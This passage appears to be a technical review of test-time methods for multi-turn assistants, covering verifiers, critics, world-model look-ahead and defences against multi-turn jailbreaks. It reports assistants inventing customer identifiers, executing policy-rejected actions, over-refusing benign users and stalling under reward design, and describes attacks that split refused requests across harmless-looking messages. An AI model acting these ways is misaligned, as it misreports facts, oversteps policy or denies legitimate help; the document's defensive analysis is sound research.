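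Switching models also raises the cost of a conversation. Providers store the conversation so far and charge less for reading it again, but a different model has to read it from the beginning. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, a history of 3,000 tokens costs as much as 300 new tokens when the same model continues, and the full 3,000 after a switch. Zhang and colleagues therefore included the price in the reward. With three commercial models, this lowered DialRouter's cost on the test set from $0.44 to $0.09, while the share of requirements fulfilled fell only from 89.9% to 88.7%. The cheapest single model cost $0.04 and fulfilled 85.1%.

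### Actions that cannot be undone

An airline's assistant may be able to change bookings and issue refunds as well as write replies, but it cannot try out a cancellation on the live system to see what happens. Several candidates also cannot share that system during a search, because if one deletes a record, it will be missing for the others. Developers often give each candidate its own copy of the system, but a company may be unable or not allowed to copy a large database.

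Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) predict the results of actions instead, in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*. The procedure is as follows:

1. The assistant proposes an action, such as moving a passenger to another flight.
2. A second model looks up relevant facts in the real system, with up to six queries that cannot change anything.
3. It predicts what the system would return, using a short program where the result requires calculation or exact copying.
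4. The assistant continues as if it had received this result, until it has a complete sequence of actions.
5. After producing several such sequences, the software scores them and runs only the best one on the real system.

Each query can depend on the result of the one before. A customer record may list an account, which is covered by a fare policy, which contains an exception that decides the case. If each of the first three queries can lead to any of ten next queries, a method that chooses each query after seeing the last result needs four. A method that must choose all its queries in advance may need about 1,000. In the experiments, choosing the queries in advance lowered GPT-5.4's success on airline tasks from 82% to 74%.

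The airline tasks come from tau-bench, a test in which an assistant talks to a simulated customer and uses a company's booking tools. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, success rose from 62% with one candidate to 78% with four and 86% with 16. There are only 50 airline tasks, so this is a rise from 31 successes to 43. On 114 retail tasks, success rose from 66.7% to 89.5%. A simpler method, which predicts results from a fixed description of the system, reached only 60% on the airline tasks and 19.3% on the retail tasks with 16 candidates.

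Prediction errors still lower the success rate. Across both sets of tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 78.7% of the time with 16 candidates and predicted results, but 94.5% of the time when each candidate could act in its own copy of the system. Making four predictions for each result and combining them raised the 78.7% to 89.0%.

The loss grows as the predictions get worse. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted the next result correctly 82.2% of the time on office tasks, where its success rate with 16 candidates was about 8 points lower than with real copies. On AppWorld, a test with nine everyday apps, it predicted correctly only 41.1% of the time, and the gap was 36 points.

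In a live conversation, the customer's answers are harder to predict than the booking system's. A query can show which flights have free seats, but not whether the customer will accept a stopover. The safer approach is to carry out only the next step of the best sequence, wait for the real answer and plan again. The assistant should also repeat its queries just before an irreversible action, because someone else may have taken the last seat.

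### Choosing between a turn score, look-ahead and tree search

The choice depends on how long the user can wait, how far ahead a reply's effects appear and how long a simulation stays realistic.

| Method | Waiting time | Horizon | Quality of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn score from a trained verifier | Little beyond writing the candidates | Any length that the logged outcomes cover | No simulator needed during the conversation |
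| Shallow look-ahead | One to four more messages | The next turn or two | Realistic for one or two exchanges |
| Tree search | Tens of seconds with a language model, a few with a cheap substitute | Several turns, where later choices matter | Realistic for several exchanges |

Waiting time is the easiest to check, since it is roughly the number of messages simulated one after another multiplied by the time each one takes. If the wait is too long, adding parallel machines won't help. The developer then has to shorten the simulation, replace the simulated user with something faster, or do the search in advance.

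Simulation quality also limits how many turns ahead it is useful to simulate. If each simulated exchange has a 90% chance of being realistic, independently of the others, five in a row have only a 59% chance of all being realistic. A developer can find the useful depth from logged sessions with known results. They start simulations from the middle of each session, have a verifier score them after one, two and four turns, and compare the scores with the known results. They can then stop at the depth beyond which the scores no longer predict the results any better.

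The rainfall course has logs and test results, and its students expect a hint within a few seconds, so a turn score is the natural default. Shallow look-ahead can help when the two best candidates have nearly equal scores. The simulator generates eight student answers to each candidate in parallel, and a verifier trained to score histories ending in a student message scores the 16 results. This takes about as long as generating one more message. Look-ahead helps only if the verifier's scores are more accurate when the history includes the student's answer. It would not improve on a perfect verifier, whose score for a reply would already equal the average over all possible answers.

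Full tree search with a language model is too slow for these sessions, but the developer can run it overnight on logged histories and use the results as training labels for the verifier.

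## Checking each reply against rules and the state of the conversation

Developers can often write down part of what makes a reply acceptable. An airline has a refund policy, a therapist follows a protocol, and the rainfall course forbids the assistant from writing the function. Software can enforce such rules by checking each reply before the user sees it. Unlike look-ahead and learned turn scores, this doesn't require predicting how the conversation will end.

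Whether a reply breaks a rule often depends on earlier turns. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) includes a test conversation in which a simulated customer wanted a full refund for a flight and claimed to have booked it ten hours earlier. The booking system showed an older date, and without insurance, the policy allowed refunds for this type of ticket only within 24 hours of booking. The assistant was about to issue the refund when a verifier blocked it. The assistant then explained the policy and, when the customer insisted, passed the case to a human agent, which was the correct outcome.

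### The checking loop

At each turn, a system of this kind goes through five steps:

1. It updates its record of the conversation's state with the user's message and any new data.
2. The base model writes one or more candidate replies or actions.
3. A verifier checks every candidate against every rule that applies in this state.
4. The software chooses a candidate that passes, or has the base model repair one that fails.
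5. It sends the reply, asks the user for missing information or hands the conversation to a person.

The state should record where each fact came from. The refund case has two booking times, one from the customer and one from the system, and the rule has to use the system's whether the customer is mistaken or lying. *User State Verification in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a vendor's study of shopping assistants, rebuilds the customer's state from transaction logs and checks the assistant's claims against fixed rules. In an experiment with 42 people, those whose assistant had this check trusted the assistant more and rated it as more factually correct.

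A rule is easier to check when it is split into small statements. The refund rule has four: the reply promises a refund, the ticket is basic economy, the customer booked it more than 24 hours ago, and there is no insurance. If all four are true, the reply breaks the rule. A program can look up the last three, so a language model only has to judge the first. *RvLLM* (2025) works similarly. Experts write the rules in a formal language, a language model decides which basic statements are true of the text, and a program works out what follows from them. If the booking date is missing, the program cannot evaluate the rule, and the assistant should look up the date or ask for it before promising a refund.

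### When no candidate passes

Selection works well if the base model often follows the rules. If 30% of its replies pass, the chance that at least one of three candidates passes is 66%. If only 5% pass, the chance is 14% with three candidates and 56% with sixteen. Repair is then the better choice, because it shows the model which rule it broke. Telling the coding assistant "Remove the finished loop and ask about the last dry spell" helps it more than retrying the same prompt.

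Repair depends on how the base model responds to criticism. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß) found large differences between models when users corrected them on maths questions. Some almost completely resisted appropriate corrections, while others were easy to manipulate. An easily manipulated model will also follow a mistaken verifier.

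Allowing many repair attempts has little benefit. The system that Sah and colleagues tested allowed three attempts per turn. Of its 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections, over 95% ended after one rejection, and only 28 reached the limit. In those 28, the verifier gave the same reason each time. The system then carried out the last proposed action anyway, and only one of the 28 conversations succeeded. This may be acceptable in an experiment, but a deployed system should not carry out a rejected action when the rule protects someone's money or safety.

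After one or two failed repairs, the next step depends on why they failed. If a fact is missing, the assistant can ask for it. If the request needs an exception that only staff can grant, the assistant can hand the conversation to them with a short summary, so the customer does not have to start again. Otherwise, it can send a prepared reply that is known to pass, such as a request that the student trace the function by hand on a list ending in three dry days. If every candidate breaks only a minor rule, such as by running slightly over a word limit, the software can send the best one.

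### A therapy protocol and a changing patient

Some rules depend on the user's state of mind, which no database records. In therapy, a question that suits a calm patient may overwhelm a distressed one. *RAVR-S* (Pelekhov, 2026) presents a system for such conversations, with a verifier that applies 58 checks, sorted into types, and lists which ones each reply satisfies or violates. A separate language-model call estimates the patient's trust, distress and fatigue, each from 0 to 3. The base model writes three candidates, and the system scores them against how it expects the patient's state to develop. It picks the best one and, if necessary, repairs the specific violations. A simpler version, RAVR, checks and repairs replies without tracking the patient's state.

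In the first stage of a human study, ten people made 1,440 judgements of replies from four systems. Self-Refine, the self-rewriting method also compared with TRAVER, had the highest average win rate, 73.5%. RAVR, which checks replies against rules and repairs violations, came second with 60.7%, ahead of a method that generates three replies (34.3%) and the plain model (31.3%). Perhaps the judges preferred Self-Refine because they valued qualities, such as warmth, that RAVR's rules did not cover.

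In the second stage, 20 people with advanced degrees in psychology compared RAVR-S with the two strongest alternatives on three-turn dialogues. They preferred RAVR-S in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, and their agreement beyond chance was high, at 0.82.

This is a striking reversal, but the figure depends on how ties are counted. If 10% of comparisons were ties, RAVR-S won 85% of all comparisons, and if 40% were ties, it won 57%. The dialogues were also chosen to be sensitive to the patient's state, which favours a system that tracks it. With only three turns, an error in the estimated state has little time to affect later replies. RAVR-S adds both state tracking and a choice among candidates, so the result does not show how much each contributes.

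Pelekhov also ran simulated eight-turn sessions covering four kinds of therapy. RAVR-S followed the protocol 90% of the time and put potentially harmful pressure on the patient in 4.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for Self-Refine. Those two pressure rates match 1/24 and 9/24, so they could come from as few as 24 cases per system, with only one harmful case for RAVR-S. The high adherence is also less impressive if the benchmark tests the same rules that RAVR-S enforces before sending a reply.

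The results for RAVR-S support using it to keep replies within a protocol, but none of this work measures whether the protocol helps patients when a chatbot delivers it. That would take clinical trials. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 16% of mental-health chatbots based on language models have had rigorous tests of clinical efficacy.

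### Statements that no longer hold

Users also change their minds and correct themselves. Suppose the student says that missing readings appear as −1, and the assistant concludes that the loop should skip negative numbers. Two turns later the student writes, "Sorry, they're stored as None." The assistant no longer has a reason to skip negative numbers, but its conclusion is still in the transcript.

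He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, track such changes with a dependency map, a record of every claim, its current standing and the earlier claims it rests on. A language model, the interpreter, reads each message and assigns it one or more of eight operations:

- "Observe" and "resolve" record a fact or settle a matter.
- "Hypothesise", "support", "undermine" and "revise" propose a claim or change its standing.
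- "Expand awareness" introduces something nobody had considered, and "question" notes an open issue.

An ordinary program then updates the map. In the example, the student's correction is a "revise" operation, which marks the claim about −1 as abandoned. To check a reply, the program starts at the claim the reply makes and follows the links back to everything it rests on. If $\text{Dep}^*(a)$ is the set containing claim $a$ and all its direct and indirect supports, and $S_t$ is the set of claims in good standing at turn $t$, the reply passes if

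$$\text{Dep}^*(a) \subseteq S_t$$

The reply "Your loop should skip negative numbers" fails the check because it depends on the abandoned claim. The check needs no language model and takes time proportional to the size of the map. Following the links in the other direction finds every conclusion that a correction affects. This search took less than a microsecond in a 2,000-turn conversation.

He and colleagues tested whether five language models answered questions better when the map supplied the relevant statements than when retrieval did. Retrieval searches the conversation for related passages, including outdated ones. The ranges below cover the five models, but the last two rows are averages.

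| Test | Retrieval | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions after edits to the premises, first two all correct | 36–51% | 51–63% |
| The same, all seven correct | 12–28% | 16–35% |
| Current value of a changing fact | 46–95% | 94–98% |
| Current value found by linking several facts | 4–13% | 64–74% |
| Long conversations, a premise later revised | 20.2% | 24.9% |
| Long conversations, every premise still valid | 35.3% | 34.7% |

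In the long conversations, the map did significantly better with three of the five models when the user had revised a premise, but made no significant difference with any model when every premise still held. This is to be expected from a method that removes outdated statements, and it means that the method is of little use in short conversations without corrections.

For the first four rows, the tests supply the updates in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted the updates from raw text instead, accuracy on the tests of edited premises changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. Natural conversation is harder to interpret. In a 13-turn discussion among engineers, the best interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, identified exactly the right operations for only 63% of turns. If the interpreter misses a correction, the outdated claim is still treated as valid.

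These experiments measure question answering, so they are indirect evidence about checking replies. The check also depends on an earlier step that matches the reply to a claim in the map. A 60-word hint may make several claims, some only by implication, and if that step matches the hint to the wrong claim, the result is meaningless.

The rule is also too strict for claims with several independent supports. Suppose an error message and a failed test both point to the same bug. If the student withdraws the error message, the diagnosis fails the check because one of its recorded supports is gone, even though the test alone is sufficient evidence. Extra evidence therefore makes a claim easier to reject. A developer could avoid this by recording alternative sets of supports and requiring only one set to remain complete.

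### Reviewing actions before they take effect

Assistants that use tools most need checking just before they take an action that changes something, such as a cancellation. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had a second model review GPT-4o's tool calls before the software ran them. The reviewer either criticised a call so that GPT-4o could revise it, or chose among five candidates. The table shows success rates in simulated customer service when GPT-4o was also the reviewer. The general instructions were short, and the tailored ones stressed policies and preconditions.

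| Method | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 42.0% | 62.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% |
| Repair, general instructions | 40.7% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Repair, tailored instructions | 40.7% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 52.9% |
| Selection by score, general instructions | 47.3% | 60.5% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Selection by score, tailored instructions | 46.7% | 65.8% | 48.8% | 53.8% |

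Repair has the highest average, but its whole advantage comes from the telecom tasks. On airline and retail tasks, selection with tailored instructions averages 56.3%, compared with 52.5% for no reviewer and 51.7% for the best version of repair. So the experiment does not show that repair is generally better than selection.

A reviewer can also spoil correct actions. On a separate test of single tool calls, Ta and colleagues report that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, corrected 36.8% of GPT-4o's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct calls. They describe this as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1, but the ratio ignores how often the assistant is right to begin with. If its accuracy is $a$, and the reviewer corrects a share $h$ of errors and spoils a share $g$ of correct calls, accuracy changes by

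$$(1-a)\,h - a\,g$$

which is positive only if $a < h/(h+g)$. With these rates, the reviewer helps an assistant that is right less than 76% of the time and harms a better one. GPT-4o was right about 91% of the time, so its accuracy should have fallen by about 7 points, yet the reported figure rose by about 1. The rates and the accuracy figures cannot all describe the same calls. Developers should measure both rates on their own traffic and put them into the formula.

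Some of the harm arose because the reviewer mistakenly rejected tool calls for lacking results before the calls had run. An explicit instruction that a tool call is complete without results cut unnecessary review rounds from 23% to 8% of cases.

Review also takes time. With up to five rounds, the average single call took 7.9 seconds instead of 1.3, or 6.2 times as long. Whole customer-service conversations took 384 seconds instead of 159, or 2.4 times as long. These conversations had about 40 turns, so review added nearly six seconds per turn.

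### A small model reviewing a large one

A reviewer can be less capable than the model it checks. In *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used small open-weight Qwen3 models as critics to supervise Claude 4 Sonnet, the actor. The critic intervenes only before Claude changes a company's records or, in travel planning, makes a final recommendation. It gives written feedback, and Claude revises its proposal.

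| Critic for Claude 4 Sonnet | Retail tasks | Airline tasks | Travel planning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 50.4% | 0.33 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.7% | 49.2% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.2% | 52.8% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6% | 52.8% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 54.0% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a critic | 76.5% | 54.4% | 0.42 |

All the Qwen critics improved every average, and the 8-billion-parameter one did better than Claude reviewing itself. Some of the gains are small. The untrained 8B critic added six successes in 250 attempts on the airline tasks (50 tasks, five attempts each). The consistent gains across retail, airline and travel tasks are stronger evidence than any single figure.

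To train the critic, Jiang and colleagues collected tasks on which Claude alone failed at least twice in five attempts. They ran these tasks again with an untrained critic and kept the successful runs in which it had objected at least once. They then trained the critic to reproduce its comments from those runs. This method leaves Claude unchanged, but it has the same weakness as labelling turns by the final outcome, because a needless objection in a successful run becomes a training example.

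The critic checks for wrongful refusals as well as violations. In one example, a customer with $1,131 of available credit had placed an order for $1,166.98. Claude said it could not remove items and offered to cancel the order. After the critic's feedback, Claude found cheaper versions of three items and brought the total down to $1,130.85. Running the critic only before changes to the records would miss such cases, because a refusal doesn't change the records. The critic also doesn't check the revised action before it runs, so the method improves compliance but cannot guarantee it.

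Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports that small trained critics raised the success of six coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, though no user takes part in those tasks. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) reports that written criticism helped more on hard science, maths and coding problems when the supervisor had a larger lead over the model it supervised (a correlation of 0.90). The results probably differ because the critics had to know different things. Comparing an action with a written refund policy takes less ability than finding a subtle mistake in a competition-level proof. In the rainfall course, a small model could check whether a hint contains the function, but might not be able to tell whether the hint is right about the bug.

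### Safety, success and the length of the task

An assistant can complete a task and still break the rules on the way, for example by changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity. Sah and colleagues therefore counted safe successes separately. They used the customer-service tests from tau-bench and two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the checked version, the same model planned each step, wrote the action and verified it against the policy. These are the airline results, with success counted up to a given turn:

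| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | At the end | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, unchecked | 16.0% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checked | 9.3% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, unchecked | 2.7% | 14.7% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, checked | 3.3% | 14.0% | 20.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |

With GPT-OSS-20B, checking delayed success. The checked version was nearly 7 points behind by turn 5 but had caught up by the end. With GLM-4-9B, the checked version fell behind only in longer conversations, and the final gap of 3.4 points is within the spread of the results. A fixed turn limit can therefore make a checked assistant look worse just because it needs more turns, but results from two models do not support a general rule about conversation length.

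Checking replies improved safety only slightly. GLM-4-9B's safe successes rose from one to seven in 150 attempts, and GPT-OSS-20B had none with or without checking. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's verifier blocked 94% of unsafe proposals, but only 0.6% of attempts ended in a safe success. Sah and colleagues conclude that the models cannot find a permitted alternative after a block. That is only part of the explanation, because across all checked attempts, those with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those with neither. The models did poorly on these tasks even without interruptions, so the results may not carry over to today's much stronger models.

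The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one retail conversation, the customer hesitated to share personal details, and the assistant looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the task counted as a success. Sah and colleagues propose a program that accepts only identifiers returned by earlier tool calls. It should also accept identifiers the customer has typed, or it would block the first lookup. Such a rule needs no judgement, so a program can enforce it more reliably than a language model can.

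The checked versions used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the unchecked ones. Some of the extra tokens came from the planning step, so a verifier alone would use fewer.

### How false alarms add up

Even a small rate of false alarms affects many conversations. If a checker wrongly blocks 3% of good replies, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a faultless eight-turn conversation at least once is

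$$1 - 0.97^8 \approx 0.22$$

Over 20 turns, the chance is 46%. Adding rules has the same effect as adding turns. When each of 58 checks wrongly fails one good reply in a thousand, 5.6% of good replies fail at least one check, and 37% of faultless eight-turn conversations contain at least one false alarm.

When violations are rare, a checker can block more good replies than bad ones. Suppose 2% of replies break a rule, and the checker blocks 94% of those replies and 3% of the good ones. Of every 10,000 replies, it blocks 188 bad ones and 294 good ones, so about 61% of the replies it blocks are good.

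The effect of a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it tries another candidate, the user may notice only a short delay. If it transfers the conversation to a person after every alarm, staff will receive more than a fifth of the faultless conversations from the 3% checker. Trying another candidate also helps less than it would if the checker's errors were independent, which they rarely are. A checker that mistakes a two-line illustration for a finished function will probably reject the next illustration too.

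Checking fewer replies also reduces interruptions. If only two of the eight replies involve an action with consequences, running the 3% checker on only those two lowers the share of interrupted conversations from 22% to 6%. Exact checks that take little compute, such as the one for invented identifiers, can still run on every reply.

To keep interruptions below 5% of faultless eight-turn conversations, the checker may block at most 0.64% of good replies. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, a developer needs to test it on about 470 good replies with no false alarms, or on more if any occur. The replies should come from all stages of real conversations, because a checker that works on opening messages may fail once the state is long and contains many corrections.

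## Replying when the user's intent is uncertain

Whether a reply breaks a rule can depend on what the user wants. In the rainfall course, one student is stuck and asks for the line that resets the counter. Another asks for the same line, then the next one, until the assistant has dictated the whole function. Their first messages are identical, so the assistant can tell the students apart only from the rest of the conversation.

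Attackers do the same with general-purpose assistants, spreading a request that the model would refuse over several messages that each look harmless. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran automated attacks of this kind against two small models. At the first message, their defence recognised only 18% of the attacks on one model and 29% on the other. It recognised most of the rest at the second message.

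Suppose 5% of students are trying to extract the function, and they are three times as likely as other students to ask for another finished line. After one such request, the chance that the student is one of them is 14%. If each request counts as separate evidence, the chance rises to 32% after two and 81% after four. An assistant that refuses at the first request is wrong 86% of the time, but one that waits for the fourth may already have given away most of the function.

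### Sampling guesses about intent

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, propose a method for this problem, Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling (DCGS). The base model stays frozen. Each turn has five steps:

1. The base model writes five hypotheses about the user's intent. Each pairs a guess with an instruction, such as "The student is collecting the function line by line. Ask them to explain the last line."
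2. A critic, which is a turn-level verifier, scores each hypothesis.
3. The software draws one hypothesis at random, favouring high scores.
4. The base model writes five replies based on that hypothesis.
5. A second critic scores the replies, and the software draws one in the same way.

The software samples a hypothesis $z$ with probabilities given by the softmax of the scores $Q(s, z)$, where $s$ is the history. If two hypotheses score 2.0 and 1.5, it picks the first 62% of the time.

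The score estimates the future reward of acting on the guess, not the probability that the guess is true. A guess that the user has bad intentions can therefore score well just because acting on it does little harm if the user is innocent.

Each critic is a small network on top of a frozen open-weight model, Zephyr-7B-beta. Training took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. The method needs only text from the base model, so it also works with closed models.

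### Rewards for help and harmlessness

In training, each simulated user is labeled benign or hostile, but the assistant does not see the label. The reward for each turn is the sum of two scores, helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness is 1 if the user is benign and a language-model judge finds that the reply meets the request, and 0 otherwise. Harmlessness is 1 if a guard model, a classifier for unsafe text, rates the reply as safe, and 0 otherwise. A safe and useful answer to a benign user earns 2, a refusal earns 1 with either kind of user, and a harmful answer to a hostile user earns 0.

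Under these scores, an answer that is harmful only if the user is malicious averages $2p$, where $p$ is the chance that the user is benign. A refusal scores 1, so answering is better when $p$ is above 0.5. That threshold seems too low when a harmful answer could injure someone. If a harmful answer scored −9 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 0.91.

The critic learns by temporal differences, with the target

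$$Q^{\text{target}}(s,z) = r(s,z) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',z')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the history after the user's next message, $z'$ is a hypothesis that the base model would write at that point, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the reward for this turn is 1 and the next turn's hypotheses have an average score of 3, the target is 3.97.

Adding up the rewards as described favours stalling, because a simulated conversation ends as soon as the assistant meets a benign user's request. Answering at once earns 2, but a safe, useless reply followed by the answer earns 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. The published success rates would not show stalling because they count help at any turn. A developer could remove the incentive and keep the threshold at 0.5 by giving 1 for help, 0 for a safe but unhelpful reply and −1 for harm.

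The reply critic also gets a reward for similarity between the reply and the chosen hypothesis. Training divides this reward among the reply's tokens by removing one or two important tokens at a time and measuring how far the reward falls. Removing pairs matters for sentences such as "Do not transfer to accounts that are not verified", where removing one "not" makes the instruction dangerous and removing both makes it safe again. The reply's final score is the average over its tokens. On clinical conversations, dividing the reward this way worked better than giving every token an equal share.

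### The sign of the regret term

A second version, Robust DCGS (RDCGS), is meant to hold up better when the user turns out to be hostile. It adds another critic, $\delta$:

$$\delta(s,z) = r(s,z) - r_{\min}(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s',z')\big]$$

where $r_{\min}(s)$ is the lowest reward among the hypotheses sampled at this turn. The software then applies the softmax to

$$\beta\, Q(s,z) - (1-\beta)\, \delta(s,z)$$

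The appendix gives a default of $\beta = 0.2$, the best of the values from 0.1 to 0.9.

The minus sign contradicts the stated aim, because the formula subtracts $r - r_{\min}$, which Belaire and colleagues describe as the improvement over the worst plausible intent. All hypotheses at a turn share the same $r_{\min}$, so at $\beta = 0.2$ the current reward enters the score as $0.2r - 0.8r = -0.6r$. If three hypotheses earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and nothing follows, the software picks them with probabilities of 16%, 30% and 54%, so it favors the worst one. With a plus sign, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

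Over several turns the effect is less clear-cut. If $M$ is the discounted sum of the minimum rewards at this and later turns, then $\delta = Q - M$, and the score becomes

$$(2\beta - 1)\,Q + (1-\beta)\,M$$

At $\beta = 0.2$ this is $-0.6Q + 0.8M$. The second term favours conversations in which even the worst option does well, which fits the aim, but the first penalises high expected reward whenever $\beta$ is below 0.5.

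The sign probably comes from earlier work on agents such as self-driving cars, whose sensors an attacker can fool. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023) keep the action fixed and compare its value in the situation the sensors show with its lowest value across the situations that might be real. A large difference means the action could turn out much worse than it looks, so it makes sense to minimise the difference. The equivalent in a conversation would be to keep the reply fixed and vary the user, whereas RDCGS compares the assistant's own options. If the user were varied, an answer that earns 2 with a benign user and 0 with a hostile one would have a regret of 2, and a refusal would have none.

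RDCGS nevertheless stopped more attacks than the plain version in nearly every test. The code may use a different sign from the printed formula, or the $M$ term may dominate in practice. Anyone implementing the method should first run the selection step on a few hypotheses with known rewards to see which it favours.

### What the guarantee covers

Belaire and colleagues prove that softmax resampling never lowers the expected score, and raises it whenever there are at least two candidates and their scores can differ. Softmax gives higher-scoring candidates more probability, so the weighted average score is at least as high as the unweighted average. As the number of candidates grows, the resampled distribution approaches an exponential tilting of the base model.

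Suppose half of the base model's hypotheses have a value of 1 and half have 0, so a single draw is worth 0.50 on average. With two candidates, both are good 25% of the time. Exactly one is good 50% of the time, and the software picks it with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$. The expected value is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.73 ≈ 0.62. It rises to 0.69 with five candidates and can never exceed 0.73. Always taking the highest score would give 0.97 with five candidates, so the softmax gives up much of the possible gain, but it is less affected by mistaken scores.

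The theorem's guarantee concerns the critic's estimate, which may be wrong. If the critic confuses the two kinds of hypothesis, the theorem still holds because the estimated value rises from 0.50 to 0.62, but the true value falls from 0.50 to 0.38. The theorem also holds for the regret formula with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, where resampling raises the average combined score from −0.60 to −0.37 (leaving out the shared constant) but lowers the average reward from 1.00 to 0.62.

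The proof also assumes that the base model draws its hypotheses independently. With the published prompts, the model writes them one after another, can see the earlier ones, and is told to vary them. Resampling still beats picking uniformly at random from the same list, by the critic's own score, but the proof no longer supports the comparison with the unsteered model.

### Results with simulated users

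In the experiments, a language model played the users. It received a goal from a dataset, opened with vague questions and worked towards the goal over several turns. The clinical conversations come from CARES-18k and the general requests from WildJailbreak. A defence counted as successful if the assistant neither gave a harmful answer nor tried to help the hostile user. In the most informative test, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the assistant's text and the Zephyr critics did the scoring.

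| System | Clinical: attacks stopped | Clinical: benign users helped | WildJailbreak: attacks stopped | WildJailbreak: benign users helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 45.9% | 99.0% | 48.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 50.0% | 99.4% | 50.8% | 97.9% |
| No reasoning, with DCGS | 58.1% | 96.0% | 61.3% | 98.5% |
| No reasoning, with RDCGS | 75.5% | 96.2% | 71.3% | 98.5% |

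Letting the model reason before it replies stopped only about four more attacks per hundred on the clinical set, so extra reasoning alone does not explain the gain of nearly 30 points. Part of the improvement may come from the DCGS prompts, which tell the model to consider what the user wants. The experiment does not test this with a control that chooses at random among the same candidates. However, the 17-point gap between DCGS and RDCGS suggests that the scores matter too.

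About a quarter of the hostile clinical conversations still succeeded against RDCGS. It stopped 296 more attacks per 1,000 hostile conversations than the unaided model and failed 28 more users per 1,000 benign conversations, although the second difference is within the spread of the results. Taken at face value, these rates mean that when fewer than about 9% of conversations are hostile, the additional benign users who lose their answer outnumber the additional attacks stopped. RDCGS can still be worth using in that case if a harmful answer is much worse than a missing one.

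The main comparison used Zephyr as the base model for DCGS. The table gives the percentage of attacks stopped on each dataset. The last column gives the percentage of benign users helped, averaged over the first three datasets. It excludes HarmBench because that dataset contains only harmful requests.

| Method | Clinical | WildJailbreak | RedBench | HarmBench | Benign users helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
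| RDCGS | 62.5 | 69.0 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 93.3 |
| DCGS | 56.1 | 60.5 | 56.6 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| CAT (a model retrained on attacks) | 65.0 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| DCR (a model retrained to refuse less) | 17.3 | 23.2 | 56.7 | 49.0 | 91.6 |
| TPO (rewriting after written feedback) | 14.0 | 60.0 | 52.1 | 38.9 | 94.7 |
| SmoothLLM (random changes to the prompt) | 2.0 | 56.0 | 15.0 | 13.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o, unaided | 5.0 | 45.0 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 96.3 |

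CAT stopped slightly more attacks than RDCGS on the clinical set but failed a fifth of the benign users there. Some of the other methods target different attacks. SmoothLLM, for instance, is designed to disrupt strings of odd characters, which a patient, polite attacker doesn't need. The comparison also omits Zephyr without the critics, so it doesn't show how much they improved the base model.

The share of benign users that RDCGS helps depends heavily on the base model. On WildJailbreak, it helped 85.4% of them with Qwen3.5-9B but only 74.4% with a Llama model.

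### Other defences that follow the conversation

THRD, a system from Ma and colleagues, needs no training. A language model rates the current message from 1 to 5, and the software adds a penalty if the history looks like an attack or the last reply may have helped one. The penalty counts in full when the current message scores 1 and not at all when it scores 5. The system answers with extra care if the total is above 2.0 and refuses if it is above 3.5. Against X-Teaming, an attack run by several cooperating models, THRD cut the attack's success rate on HarmBench requests from 100% to 4.0% with one base model and from 86.7% to 1.6% with another.

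These rates are much lower than those RDCGS achieved, though on different attacks, but THRD has two serious drawbacks in a live conversation: its checks take 15 to 22 seconds per turn, and after one refusal it refuses everything else the user writes. Without that rule, attack success in one test rose from 1.6% to 5.2%. Ma and colleagues report that refusals of safe but alarming-looking prompts rose by only 2.8 percentage points, but they tested single prompts, so the figure doesn't include later messages that the rule would block. At the 3% false-alarm rate used earlier for rule checkers, THRD would permanently cut off 22% of harmless eight-turn conversations.

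Benign users could often recover from a refusal by explaining what they want. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests this with users whose first message resembles a malicious request and who then clarify their intent. The models met between 37.0% and 75.2% of these users' needs, so even without a permanent block, many models gave too little weight to the explanation.

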